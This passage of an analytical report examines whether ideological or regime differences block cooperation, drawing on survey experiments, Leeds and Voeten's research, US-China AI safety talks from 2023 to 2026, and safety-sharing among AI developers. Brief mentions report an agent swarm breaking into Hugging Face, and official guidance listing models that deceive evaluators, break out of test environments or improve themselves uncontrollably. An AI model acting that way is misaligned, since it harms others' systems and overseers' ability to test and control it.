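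The analysis covered 908 people, about 227 in each group. Overall, 64% supported cooperation. The coefficients that Ghosn and Bayram report imply the following levels of support in the four groups:

| Ramsey's party | He had only opposed cooperation | He had demonised Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 73% | 52% |
| Democrat | 69% | 62% |

When a Republican senator insulted Iran, support for cooperation fell by 21 points, and the share who strongly supported it fell from 20% to 9%. When the senator was a Democrat, support fell by only seven points, which could be partly chance with groups of this size. Even where support was lowest, about half the respondents were willing to work with a country that their own senator had compared to the devil.

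Ghosn and Bayram conclude that insulting a rival limits a politician's ability to cooperate with it later. But respondents may have trusted Senator Ramsey's new advice less because it was a bigger reversal when he had insulted Iran, without thinking any worse of Iran. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Ramsey both insulted Iran and recommended working with it. A version in which a different politician recommended cooperation would help.

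Reagan won Senate approval for his missile treaty after the "evil empire" speech, which seems to conflict with this result. But Reagan had more than four years and a new Soviet leader to help explain his change of course, while Ramsey changed his mind within a single news item. Being a Republican did not by itself reduce Ramsey's support, since a Republican who had opposed cooperation in plain language got at least as much support as a Democrat. This is consistent with the idea that a reputation for toughness protects a leader who makes a deal, provided he has not demonised the other side.

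The experiment did not vary Iran's form of government, so it tests the effect of hostile language rather than of objections to a rival's values. The insult also included the claim that Iran was determined to take over and destroy the region, which gave respondents who believed it a strategic reason to refuse cooperation as well as a moral one. The cooperation was also directed against a third party rather than at preventing an accident. Ghosn and Bayram think people might be more comfortable working with an enemy on something like climate change, but still expect demonising language to reduce support.

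Fear of ISIS had no clear effect on willingness to work with Iran. Under Walt's balance-of-threat theory, the most frightened people should be the most willing to accept an unpleasant partner. But ISIS had lost nearly all its territory by late 2018, so the shared threat may have seemed too small to matter.

A partner's conduct may influence people more than its identity. *How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* reports survey experiments with 4,181 people in the United States and China. In both countries, people responded more strongly to statements about a trading partner's bad behaviour than about its good behaviour, largely regardless of who the partner was. Even between countries that like each other, a broken promise may therefore harm attitudes toward cooperation more than a kept promise improves them.

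An older experiment is closer to safety cooperation because it was about arms control. Ghosn and Bayram describe research from 1990 in which Americans were more likely to endorse a disarmament plan, and to think it good for the United States, if they believed that Reagan rather than Gorbachev had proposed it. The terms were the same, so neither the balance of power nor the quality of inspections can explain the difference. Some of the suspicion was reasonable, though. A rival is unlikely to propose a plan that hurts it, so Gorbachev's support was some evidence that the terms suited Moscow.

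Ghosn and Bayram suspect that hostile images affect leaders less than they affect survey respondents, because leaders see secret intelligence and have more time to think. But they also note that President George H. W. Bush changed his mind about Gorbachev only after a long run of evidence, ending with the fall of the Berlin Wall. In experiments on attitudes to the World Trade Organization (WTO), angry talk of leaving it reduced support among American policymakers as well as the public.

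A survey experiment that shows people a single paragraph may also understate the effect of years of hostile coverage. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home* finds that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat between 2010 and 2020. Americans who join an experiment on China today have already heard a lot of such language, so one more insult may add little.

### Whether unlike governments cooperate less

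Researchers who study what governments do do not have to rely on ordinary people's opinions, but they cannot assign regimes to countries at random. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) used COPDAB, a Cold War database of friendly and hostile dealings between governments, coded from press reports. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more readily than mixed pairs.

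Leeds predicted this result without assuming that governments prefer partners with similar values, although it looks like evidence of such a preference. In her model, political institutions affect how well leaders can commit to future actions, how much they suffer if a policy fails, and how easily they can adjust when circumstances change. Two leaders with similar constraints find it easier to reach an agreement. A democratic leader who would suffer badly if an agreement failed has reason to be wary of a dictator who could abandon it with little consequence, whatever either thinks of the other's ideology. Davis and Leeds (1999), in *Beneath the Surface*, likewise conclude from the whole range of friendly and hostile dealings between 1953 and 1978 that peace among democracies is only the most visible effect of domestic political structure.

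The Cold War is the main reason for doubt, because many democracies belonged to one bloc and many communist autocracies to the other. Governments of the same type therefore often shared an enemy, an alliance and a trading system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that allied pairs of states sign an agreement in 60% of years and other pairs in 20%, and that regime type has no effect of its own. If half of the pairs with similar regimes are allied, similar pairs will sign in 40% of years on average (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20). If a tenth of the mixed pairs are allied, mixed pairs will sign in 24% (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20). A researcher who ignored alliances would find a 16-point gap and might wrongly attribute it to regime type.

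Comparing allied pairs only with other allied pairs would remove this false effect, but it could also hide a real effect of values. If two governments became allies because they had similar values, those values promoted cooperation through the alliance. Realists and Haas disagree about whether similar values lead governments to become allies, so a statistical adjustment can't settle their dispute.

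The finding about autocracies has held up reasonably well. Haggard and Cottiero (2021) cite a 2014 article by Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez as evidence that authoritarian governments also act collectively. Mattes and Rodríguez compared different kinds of autocracy and found single-party governments more cooperative than personal dictatorships. Treating all autocracies alike would therefore underrate a country like China as a partner. According to Haggard and Cottiero, authoritarian governments also use their regional organisations to weaken the prospects for democracy. Such cooperation protects the members' hold on power, as Haas's idea of regime vulnerability would predict, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work with a democracy on a shared danger.

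Tarlea and Weiler later studied 1,567 documents that WTO members submitted during the Doha Round of trade negotiations between 2000 and 2012. They concluded that neither regime type nor trade between two countries was enough on its own to explain which pairs cooperated. The two factors worked together, so an estimate of the effect of regime type that ignores trade could be misleading.

### Ideology in treaties and organisations

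Regime type is a crude measure of values, since two democracies can disagree about much else. In *Ideology and International Institutions*, Voeten (2021) instead uses votes in the UN General Assembly. A statistical model places each country on a line so that countries that usually vote alike are close together. A country's position is called its ideal point, and the distance between two ideal points measures ideological difference.

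Voeten examined when countries joined 48 international organisations with some power to mediate, judge or enforce. He compared each country with itself over time and controlled for its region, its level of democracy, its exports to existing members and its alliances with them. Countries were more likely to join organisations whose members voted as they did. A typical change in ideological distance had about twice the effect of a typical change in a country's own level of democracy.

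Similarity of regime was a much weaker predictor of which organisations countries joined. Democracies joined more organisations regardless of who the members were, but Voeten found no consistent evidence that countries preferred organisations whose members were about as democratic as themselves. If governments choose partners by their values, they seem to care more about views on world order than about whether the partner holds elections.

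He found a similar but modest pattern in military alliances between 1946 and 2016. When two countries moved one unit further apart in their UN voting, the similarity of their alliances fell by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical alliances. The United States is around four or five units from the countries furthest from it, so even an ideological shift that large goes with a fall of only 0.12 to 0.15. Alliance similarity was about half as strongly associated with shared democracy as with UN voting.

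UN votes are a questionable measure of values because a government may vote with another because they are allies or because it wants aid. Haas's measure is less exposed to this problem, since it relies on leaders' domestic goals. Voeten finds that UN votes and membership have matched more closely over time, and suggests that joining an organisation may change a country's policies and so shift its ideal point. Existing members can also turn applicants away. Voeten accepts that his results don't establish that ideology causes countries to join.

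Voeten's method compresses economic, security and other preferences into one dimension, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Ideology and International Institutions*. This hides which issues governments disagree on, and that matters for safety. Two governments could be far apart on trade and human rights but agree that nobody should lose track of a nuclear warhead.

Most of the organisations in these data do not exist mainly to reduce a danger shared by all their members, and those that do can be quite different. Voeten points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is most useful in countries such as Iran that belong to few other organisations. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons and then joined the body that inspects them. This is weak evidence of willing cooperation, but it shows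 that a hostile government can enter an inspection system without first moving closer to its opponents' values.

The United States has stayed out of several treaties that most of its democratic allies joined, including the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Voeten connects these refusals to a growing ideological gap between the United States and most other countries, including Western ones. Doubts about verification are a competing explanation for at least the test ban refusal, because American senators who opposed that treaty argued that other countries could cheat undetected.

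Voeten also finds reason for caution about organisations that admit only like-minded states. Pairs of countries that belong to very different organisations have more military disputes, while the number of organisations they share makes little difference. He argues that a successful organisation can widen the gap between its members and everyone else. But countries that were already hostile would also tend to join different organisations, so exclusion may be partly a result of the conflict.

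### Asking the public about AI

A poll of Americans on whether their government should work with China on AI safety can show how popular the idea is. It can't show whether opposition is due to China's form of government, because the name "China" also makes people think of a military rival, a trading partner and reports of stolen technology. Chinese polls about working with the United States have the same limitation.

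An experiment could come closer to isolating the effect of a rival's form of government by describing an unnamed country whose AI companies are about as advanced as those in the respondent's country. Some respondents would read that the country holds free elections, and others that a single party rules it. Some in each group would also read that inspectors could reliably check whether the country was keeping to a joint pause in AI development.

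Suppose 60% of people supported a pause with the democracy and 40% supported one with the one-party state when neither deal included inspectors. If adding inspectors raised support to 70% and 68%, most of the original gap probably came from fear of cheating. If it raised support to 70% and 50%, the 20-point gap would remain despite good verification, and distaste for the regime would be a more likely explanation.

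## Governments: the United States and China on AI safety

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI risks in May 2024 and their next in September 2026. Throughout that time, the Communist Party ruled China and the United States kept holding free elections, so the difference between their political systems cannot by itself explain why the talks lapsed and then resumed.

The table codes the main steps as cooperation, refusal or delay. Cooperation means both governments took part in something or made the same commitment. Refusal means one government declined or others left it out. Delay means the two governments did not follow up on what they had agreed.

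| Date | Step | Code | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | China attends the Bletchley Park summit | Cooperation, with limits | China is a leading AI power; critics say it uses AI for state control |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Cooperation | Managing risks |
| June 2024 to August 2026 | No official AI dialogue | Delay | Chinese complaints about export controls; later, American doubts about safety rules |
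| November 2024 | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons | Cooperation | Avoiding a catastrophic mistake |
| November 2024 | Safety institutes form a network without China | Refusal | Work among like-minded partners |
| February 2025 | The US declines to sign the Paris summit statement | Refusal | Rules would hold back industry |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to start a dialogue | Cooperation, then delay | Shared risks |
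| September 2026 | First dialogue under Trump; plan for an incident channel | Cooperation | Shared risks |
| September 2026 | Trump rules out slowing down or opening up | Refusal | Keeping the American lead |
| November 2026 | US reports an understanding on military AI | Cooperation, unwritten | Human control |

### Bletchley, Geneva and the safety institutes

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, invited China because he thought no serious AI strategy could leave out a leading AI power. His predecessor, Liz Truss, objected on grounds of values and asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Other critics worried about espionage because the press had reported in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for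 China.

Sunak kept China's invitation to the summit but limited its participation. A Chinese vice-minister came on the first day, and China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which British ministers called like-minded, agreed with AI companies on testing new models before release. China took no part. Testing reveals much more information than signing a declaration does, so a host might have excluded China to protect secrets even if it had no concern about dictatorship.

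Two weeks later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks, which took place in Geneva the following May. The two governments seem to have had different aims. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk. China saw them more as part of a steadier relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. At the meeting, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry.

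If Beijing valued the dialogue mainly as a sign of good relations, it had little reason to continue while Washington was tightening its chip controls. That would explain the lack of a second round without reference to ideology. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest. It identifies the most significant advance as Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

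China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States that July in protest at arms sales to Taiwan, so the statement did not depend on good relations. It also required little of either government, since the United States had adopted the same policy in 2022, no inspections were involved, and neither government is known to have wanted a computer to launch its missiles. Little further cooperation followed, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* notes.

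In the same month, the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most are liberal democracies, but one party has governed Singapore since 1959. Although Singapore holds contested elections and is much less authoritarian than China, its membership suggests that good relations with Washington mattered at least as much as a country's form of government. China also had no obvious body to send. It did not present its counterpart, an association of existing Chinese research institutions, until February 2025.

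### Paris and the rival plans of 2025

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said heavy regulation could kill the industry and warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of using AI to conduct surveillance and infiltrate other countries' information systems.

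The warning alone is not enough to show that values were blocking cooperation. The United States also declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed along with France, India and most of the other democracies there. Britain declined too. Since US allies supported the statement, the United States was objecting to something other than the Chinese regime.

Trump has kept to this position. At a regional summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A dislike of international rules is itself a political belief, so ideology may well have played a part in these refusals. But it differs from the kind Haas describes because it applies to friends and enemies alike.

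In July 2025 the two governments published competing plans for AI. In its plan, the United States promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It complained that some of these bodies promoted cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape facial recognition standards. A few days later China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Each government wanted to write rules for other countries, and neither plan led to talks between the two governments.

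### The summits of 2026

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two had agreed to launch an official dialogue on AI. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that worry about AI had grown in both countries since April, when Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. The governments then took four months to meet, during which a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

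Expectations for the first meeting were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quoted a consultant who thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

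Xi arrived in Washington a few days later. The White House then announced a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House did not define which incidents would qualify or what a notification should contain. The two countries' militaries were also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthrough, though some analysts thought the working groups were useful in themselves.

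The White House also said that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, but did not say whether it would use it. In 2003–04 a disagreement over two words in a letter had helped keep the two countries' weapons scientists apart. This time both governments wanted the meeting enough to overlook a difference in wording.

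The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described the agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the next round was set for 27 November. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

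Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA notes that no written statement included this. The Chinese state news agency's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention military operations. The two governments would still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

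The armed forces have made steadier progress. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But the memorandum promised in September was still unfinished. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), one reason was disagreement within the American administration. The American officials were all dealing with the same Chinese government, so its political system alone can't explain why some wanted to go faster than others.

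### American reasons for holding back

David Sacks rejected a mutual slowdown because the United States could not verify Chinese promises. After the September summit, Trump instead cited the American lead, which he put at a year or more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said the country would not be "putting on brakes".

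Good inspections would answer Sacks's stated objection but not Trump's, because even a perfectly verified pause would prevent the leading country from pulling further ahead. The United States might therefore refuse to sign an agreement even if its negotiators solved the verification problem.

Trump did not mention China's form of government in those remarks, and his treatment of Xi suggests that it was not his reason for withholding technical openness. A leader who refuses to deal with a dictatorship because doing so makes it look respectable would presumably withhold ceremony first. Trump gave Xi the first White House state visit by a Chinese leader in more than a decade, but withheld technical openness, which the public would hardly have noticed.

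Other officials have said they do not aim to change China's system. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was seeking neither regime change nor the "strangulation of China", but he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump was due to meet Xi again shortly afterwards, so Colby had a reason to be polite, yet he still raised the balance of power, which Beijing would not have welcomed.

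References to authoritarian rule have come mostly from people other than Bessent, such as Vance in Paris and Amodei in his September essay. Bessent usually warns about conduct. In the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he argues that American companies need to stay ahead because attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. An official could say the same about careless companies in a friendly country, though probably in milder terms.

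Some former officials argue for talks entirely on the basis of American self-interest. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a form of self-preservation because it shows Washington what China is doing with AI and where it is failing. She also asked how the United States could understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", if it cut itself off. But a Chinese official who read that remark would have good reason to say less at the next meeting, which is a small-scale example of Coe and Vaynman's inspection trade-off.

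### Chinese fears of containment

Chinese officials have asked for talks more consistently than American officials have, but they object to what they think Washington wants from them. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that the world must keep AI under human control, and in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. A Bloomberg column republished by The Korea Times connects his objection to American export controls and blacklists, which Washington has justified by national security. Officials in Beijing fear that safety could become another justification for such measures.

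The foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay in similar terms on 14 September, when a spokesman said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Global Times went further and called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as ABC News reported. In The Indian Express, the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out that the ministry was responding to the description of China as a threat and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. Amodei's essay combined a safety proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, so Beijing was likely to judge the two together.

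American policy since the summit has given Beijing more reason for suspicion. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called such rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development, according to HK01, a Hong Kong news site. The controls are not a refusal to cooperate on safety, and the dialogue has continued despite them. But Chinese officials who have watched Washington restrict computing power in the name of security will probably suspect that a joint limit on training is also meant to suppress China's AI development.

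These complaints concern American power and how the United States uses it, not American democracy. A liberal Chinese government that was behind in chips might well make them too. China's political system could still matter if Beijing worries that Washington wants regime change. Colby denied that Washington wanted this, which suggests that he believes Beijing does worry about it. According to Haas's idea of regime vulnerability, such a worry would give Beijing a reason to reveal little.

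When a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Both the United Nations and the proposed World AI Cooperation Organization appeal to Beijing because developing countries that use cheap Chinese models could outnumber Washington's allies in a body with many members. A democracy that was second in AI would have the same incentive to prefer a large forum.

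Chinese attitudes to the danger appear to be changing. Chan argued that Chinese companies and policymakers consider runaway self-improvement remote, but the latest official guidance from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists it as a risk, along with models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to the research group Concordia AI. But the guidance isn't binding, and only five of China's ten leading developers reported any safety test results when releasing a model over the past year.

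Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), the account linked to the state broadcaster, also changed its position. Before the talks, it had warned that they might be a tool of containment. After the September meeting, it wrote that cooperation looked more likely than it had a few months earlier. It suggested that the two governments define what counts as a major risk, agree on which incidents to report and how quickly, and set some consequence for failing to report. An outlet of this kind follows official policy, so the shift is better evidence of what Beijing had decided than of what the account's writers had come to believe.

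### The distillation accusations

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies, which included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the charge groundless and accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly.

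The facts are less settled than either statement suggests. Distillation is common in the AI industry and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

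The accusation damages trust for reasons unrelated to elections or courts. If Chinese companies broke the terms of service on a large scale, and their government knew, American officials have some cause to expect broken promises elsewhere. Distillation also shrinks the lead that Trump wants to keep. And it makes joint safety testing harder, because testers have to send a model many questions and collect its answers, which a company could use for distillation. A joint testing programme could limit how many questions each side asks, but American developers would probably still be nervous.

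The New York talks went ahead despite the dispute. Both governments apparently thought they could discuss runaway agents while accusing each other of theft and monopoly. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that he expected distillation to come up at later meetings, once there was more trust. If he is right, the subject will strain the talks more than anything on the agenda so far.

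### What the two governments could usefully share

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on common protocols than on joint testing, and the agenda of autumn 2026 fits that judgement. Two governments can compare their methods for testing models without showing each other any models, and a definition of a serious incident is a common protocol.

The agenda, as Bessent and Yuyuan Tantian describe it, includes no joint research on verification, although the study lists this among the areas where rivals can most safely work together. Such research would also answer Sacks. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 partly to find out whether their instruments could monitor a treaty. If Washington's real obstacle were that it cannot check Chinese promises, a similar project on data centres would be an obvious proposal. Washington has apparently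 not proposed one, which is weak evidence that verification is not the whole obstacle, though there have been only two meetings to judge from.

Researchers in the two countries already work together on a large scale. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2023* found that American and Chinese authors produced more joint AI papers between 2010 and 2021 than any other pair of countries, about 2.5 times as many as the next pair, Britain and China. The annual number roughly quadrupled over the period, but it rose only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021. The slowdown coincided with the pandemic and with American investigations of researchers with Chinese ties. The figures cover all AI research, of which safety is a small part, but they show that the difference in regime did not stop scientists from working together. The proposed White House rule on federally funded science could reduce joint work much further.

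Domestic regulation could limit what each government can offer the other. Zhao explains that Chinese rules apply mainly when a company provides an AI service to the public. Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator stays inside a laboratory while a model is being trained. The United States doesn't require embedded evaluators either, since Amodei's plan for them is only a proposal. An accident during training could therefore happen in either country before any official knew about it, and a government can't warn its rival about something its own companies haven't reported. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers the absence of companies from the talks a serious omission because they will go on competing whatever the two governments agree.

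Even a government that knows about an accident may not communicate with its rival. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful about the AI channel because it requires the two sides to recognise a shared vulnerability but not to trust each other first. That is a fair explanation of why the governments could agree to the channel, but it is much less certain that they would use it in the first hours of a crisis, when each would suspect the other of an attack.

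### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given the pace of development and the growing number of incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. By the time her article appeared in early September, both governments had accepted this without changing their political systems.

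Haas's theory concerns leaders, not constitutions, but the timing of the US-China talks on AI still fits it badly. Biden described world politics as a contest between democracy and autocracy and Trump does not, so the ideological distance between the two countries' leaders may have shrunk in January 2025. Yet Biden's administration opened the Geneva talks, and Trump's showed little interest in AI safety in its first year. It then agreed to a dialogue in its second year, although Trump and Vance were in office throughout.

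The danger had become easier to see. Mythos appeared the month before the Beijing summit, and Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state groups as the threats the two sides need to discuss. As in the two-player example, a greater shared danger makes an agreement possible with less trust. The attack on Hugging Face came two months after the May agreement and probably helped turn it into a meeting.

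Relations had also improved for reasons unrelated to AI. Trump and Xi reached an understanding on trade in South Korea in October 2025, and Trump has relied on personal diplomacy since. The AI talks are now part of that effort. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side in 2024, but the Treasury led it in 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that the dialogue was held within the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement fits the Chinese view of AI talks as part of a stable relationship.

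Trade probably led the two governments to start talking, and the incidents of 2026 gave them a subject. The evidence can't show how much each contributed, because they came within a few months of each other. The two governments also agreed to very little. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Every step coded as cooperation in the table, from Bletchley to Shenzhen, left both countries free to build whatever they liked. The difficulty of verifying limits, the wish to win, and distrust of the other's regime could each explain why they stopped there. But distrust alone would not explain why Washington has been equally unwilling to accept limits proposed by its allies.

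The dialogue is vulnerable because the two governments linked it to trade, although the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke had urged them to keep AI safety apart from their economic disputes. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami in December. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop with it, while the danger from runaway systems is the same or greater, that would be good evidence that the two governments had resumed talks more because of the state of their relationship than because of the danger.

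## AI developers: who shares safety work with whom

AI companies can cooperate on safety without waiting for their governments, for instance by testing each other's models or sharing warnings. But they compete for the same customers, so a company that refuses to cooperate with a rival may simply be protecting its sales.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the clearest written condition for helping a competitor. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It made the promise because it worried that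 the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety.

The clause makes shared values a condition of help but does not define them. It does not mention nationality or form of government, so a Chinese project could in principle qualify and an American one could fail. It also does not specify who decides whether a project qualifies. OpenAI planned to work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", which in practice left that decision to OpenAI. A company judging a competitor has a strong commercial reason to find fault with the competitor's values.

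OpenAI later cited the clause as a safeguard in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes it and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that shares its values still stands. The Charter's page carries no notice of withdrawal, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of OpenAI's principles published in April, omits the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-minded project. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old promise because it doesn't require the other project to share OpenAI's values, but it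 is also much weaker because OpenAI no longer promises to stop competing. Altman promised to be transparent about why the company's principles change, but he did not explain why this promise was left out.

OpenAI appears never to have applied the clause. It arguably had reason to consider it in May 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it expected transformative AI by 2028. If OpenAI had believed this and thought Anthropic would get there first, the two-year trigger would have been close to being met. But OpenAI could have answered that it was equally close, and the clause covers only a project that is ahead. Two evenly matched companies could therefore race until one succeeded without triggering the clause, although OpenAI had said it feared a close race.

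### What American developers share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information, and it has since reported on their exchanges about threats and vulnerabilities in frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires applicants to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and commit to funding the forum for at least three years. The safety record includes publishing guidelines for evaluating risks and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release. None of these criteria concerns nationality, but all six members listed on the page are American, and the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a board made up of their employees. Elon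 Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral were also missing from the member list, so the absence of Chinese companies does not show that anyone kept them out.

The safety requirement makes companies with the weakest safety practices the least likely to qualify for the forum, even though they would learn the most from it and their accidents are the ones members should fear most.

Some of what the members share is directed at Chinese companies. An April 2026 Bloomberg report, published by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, describes how the three companies use the forum to detect distillation. American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit. The developers also warn that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a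 deadly pathogen. That is a safety reason, but the arrangement still looks more like an alliance against a common competitor than joint work on a common danger. It also makes Chinese membership less likely, whatever China's form of government, because members would be reluctant to discuss how they detect Chinese copying in front of a Chinese company.

OpenAI and Anthropic, each other's closest competitors, went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. They relaxed some of their usual safeguards to allow this and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Neither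 company revealed its training methods.

In the weeks between the tests and the publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models. It accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service by using Claude's coding tools while preparing a competing model, but said OpenAI could keep its access for safety testing. Anthropic could separate safety testing from commercial use, so the dispute did not force it to give up the safety work.

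CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were considering a more permanent arrangement, a body that would set safety standards for the industry. They had first wanted federal oversight, and they modelled their plan on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight.

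### Promises by Chinese companies

Chinese developers have made some of the same promises as American ones. In May 2024, the Beijing company Zhipu was among 16 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that signed safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

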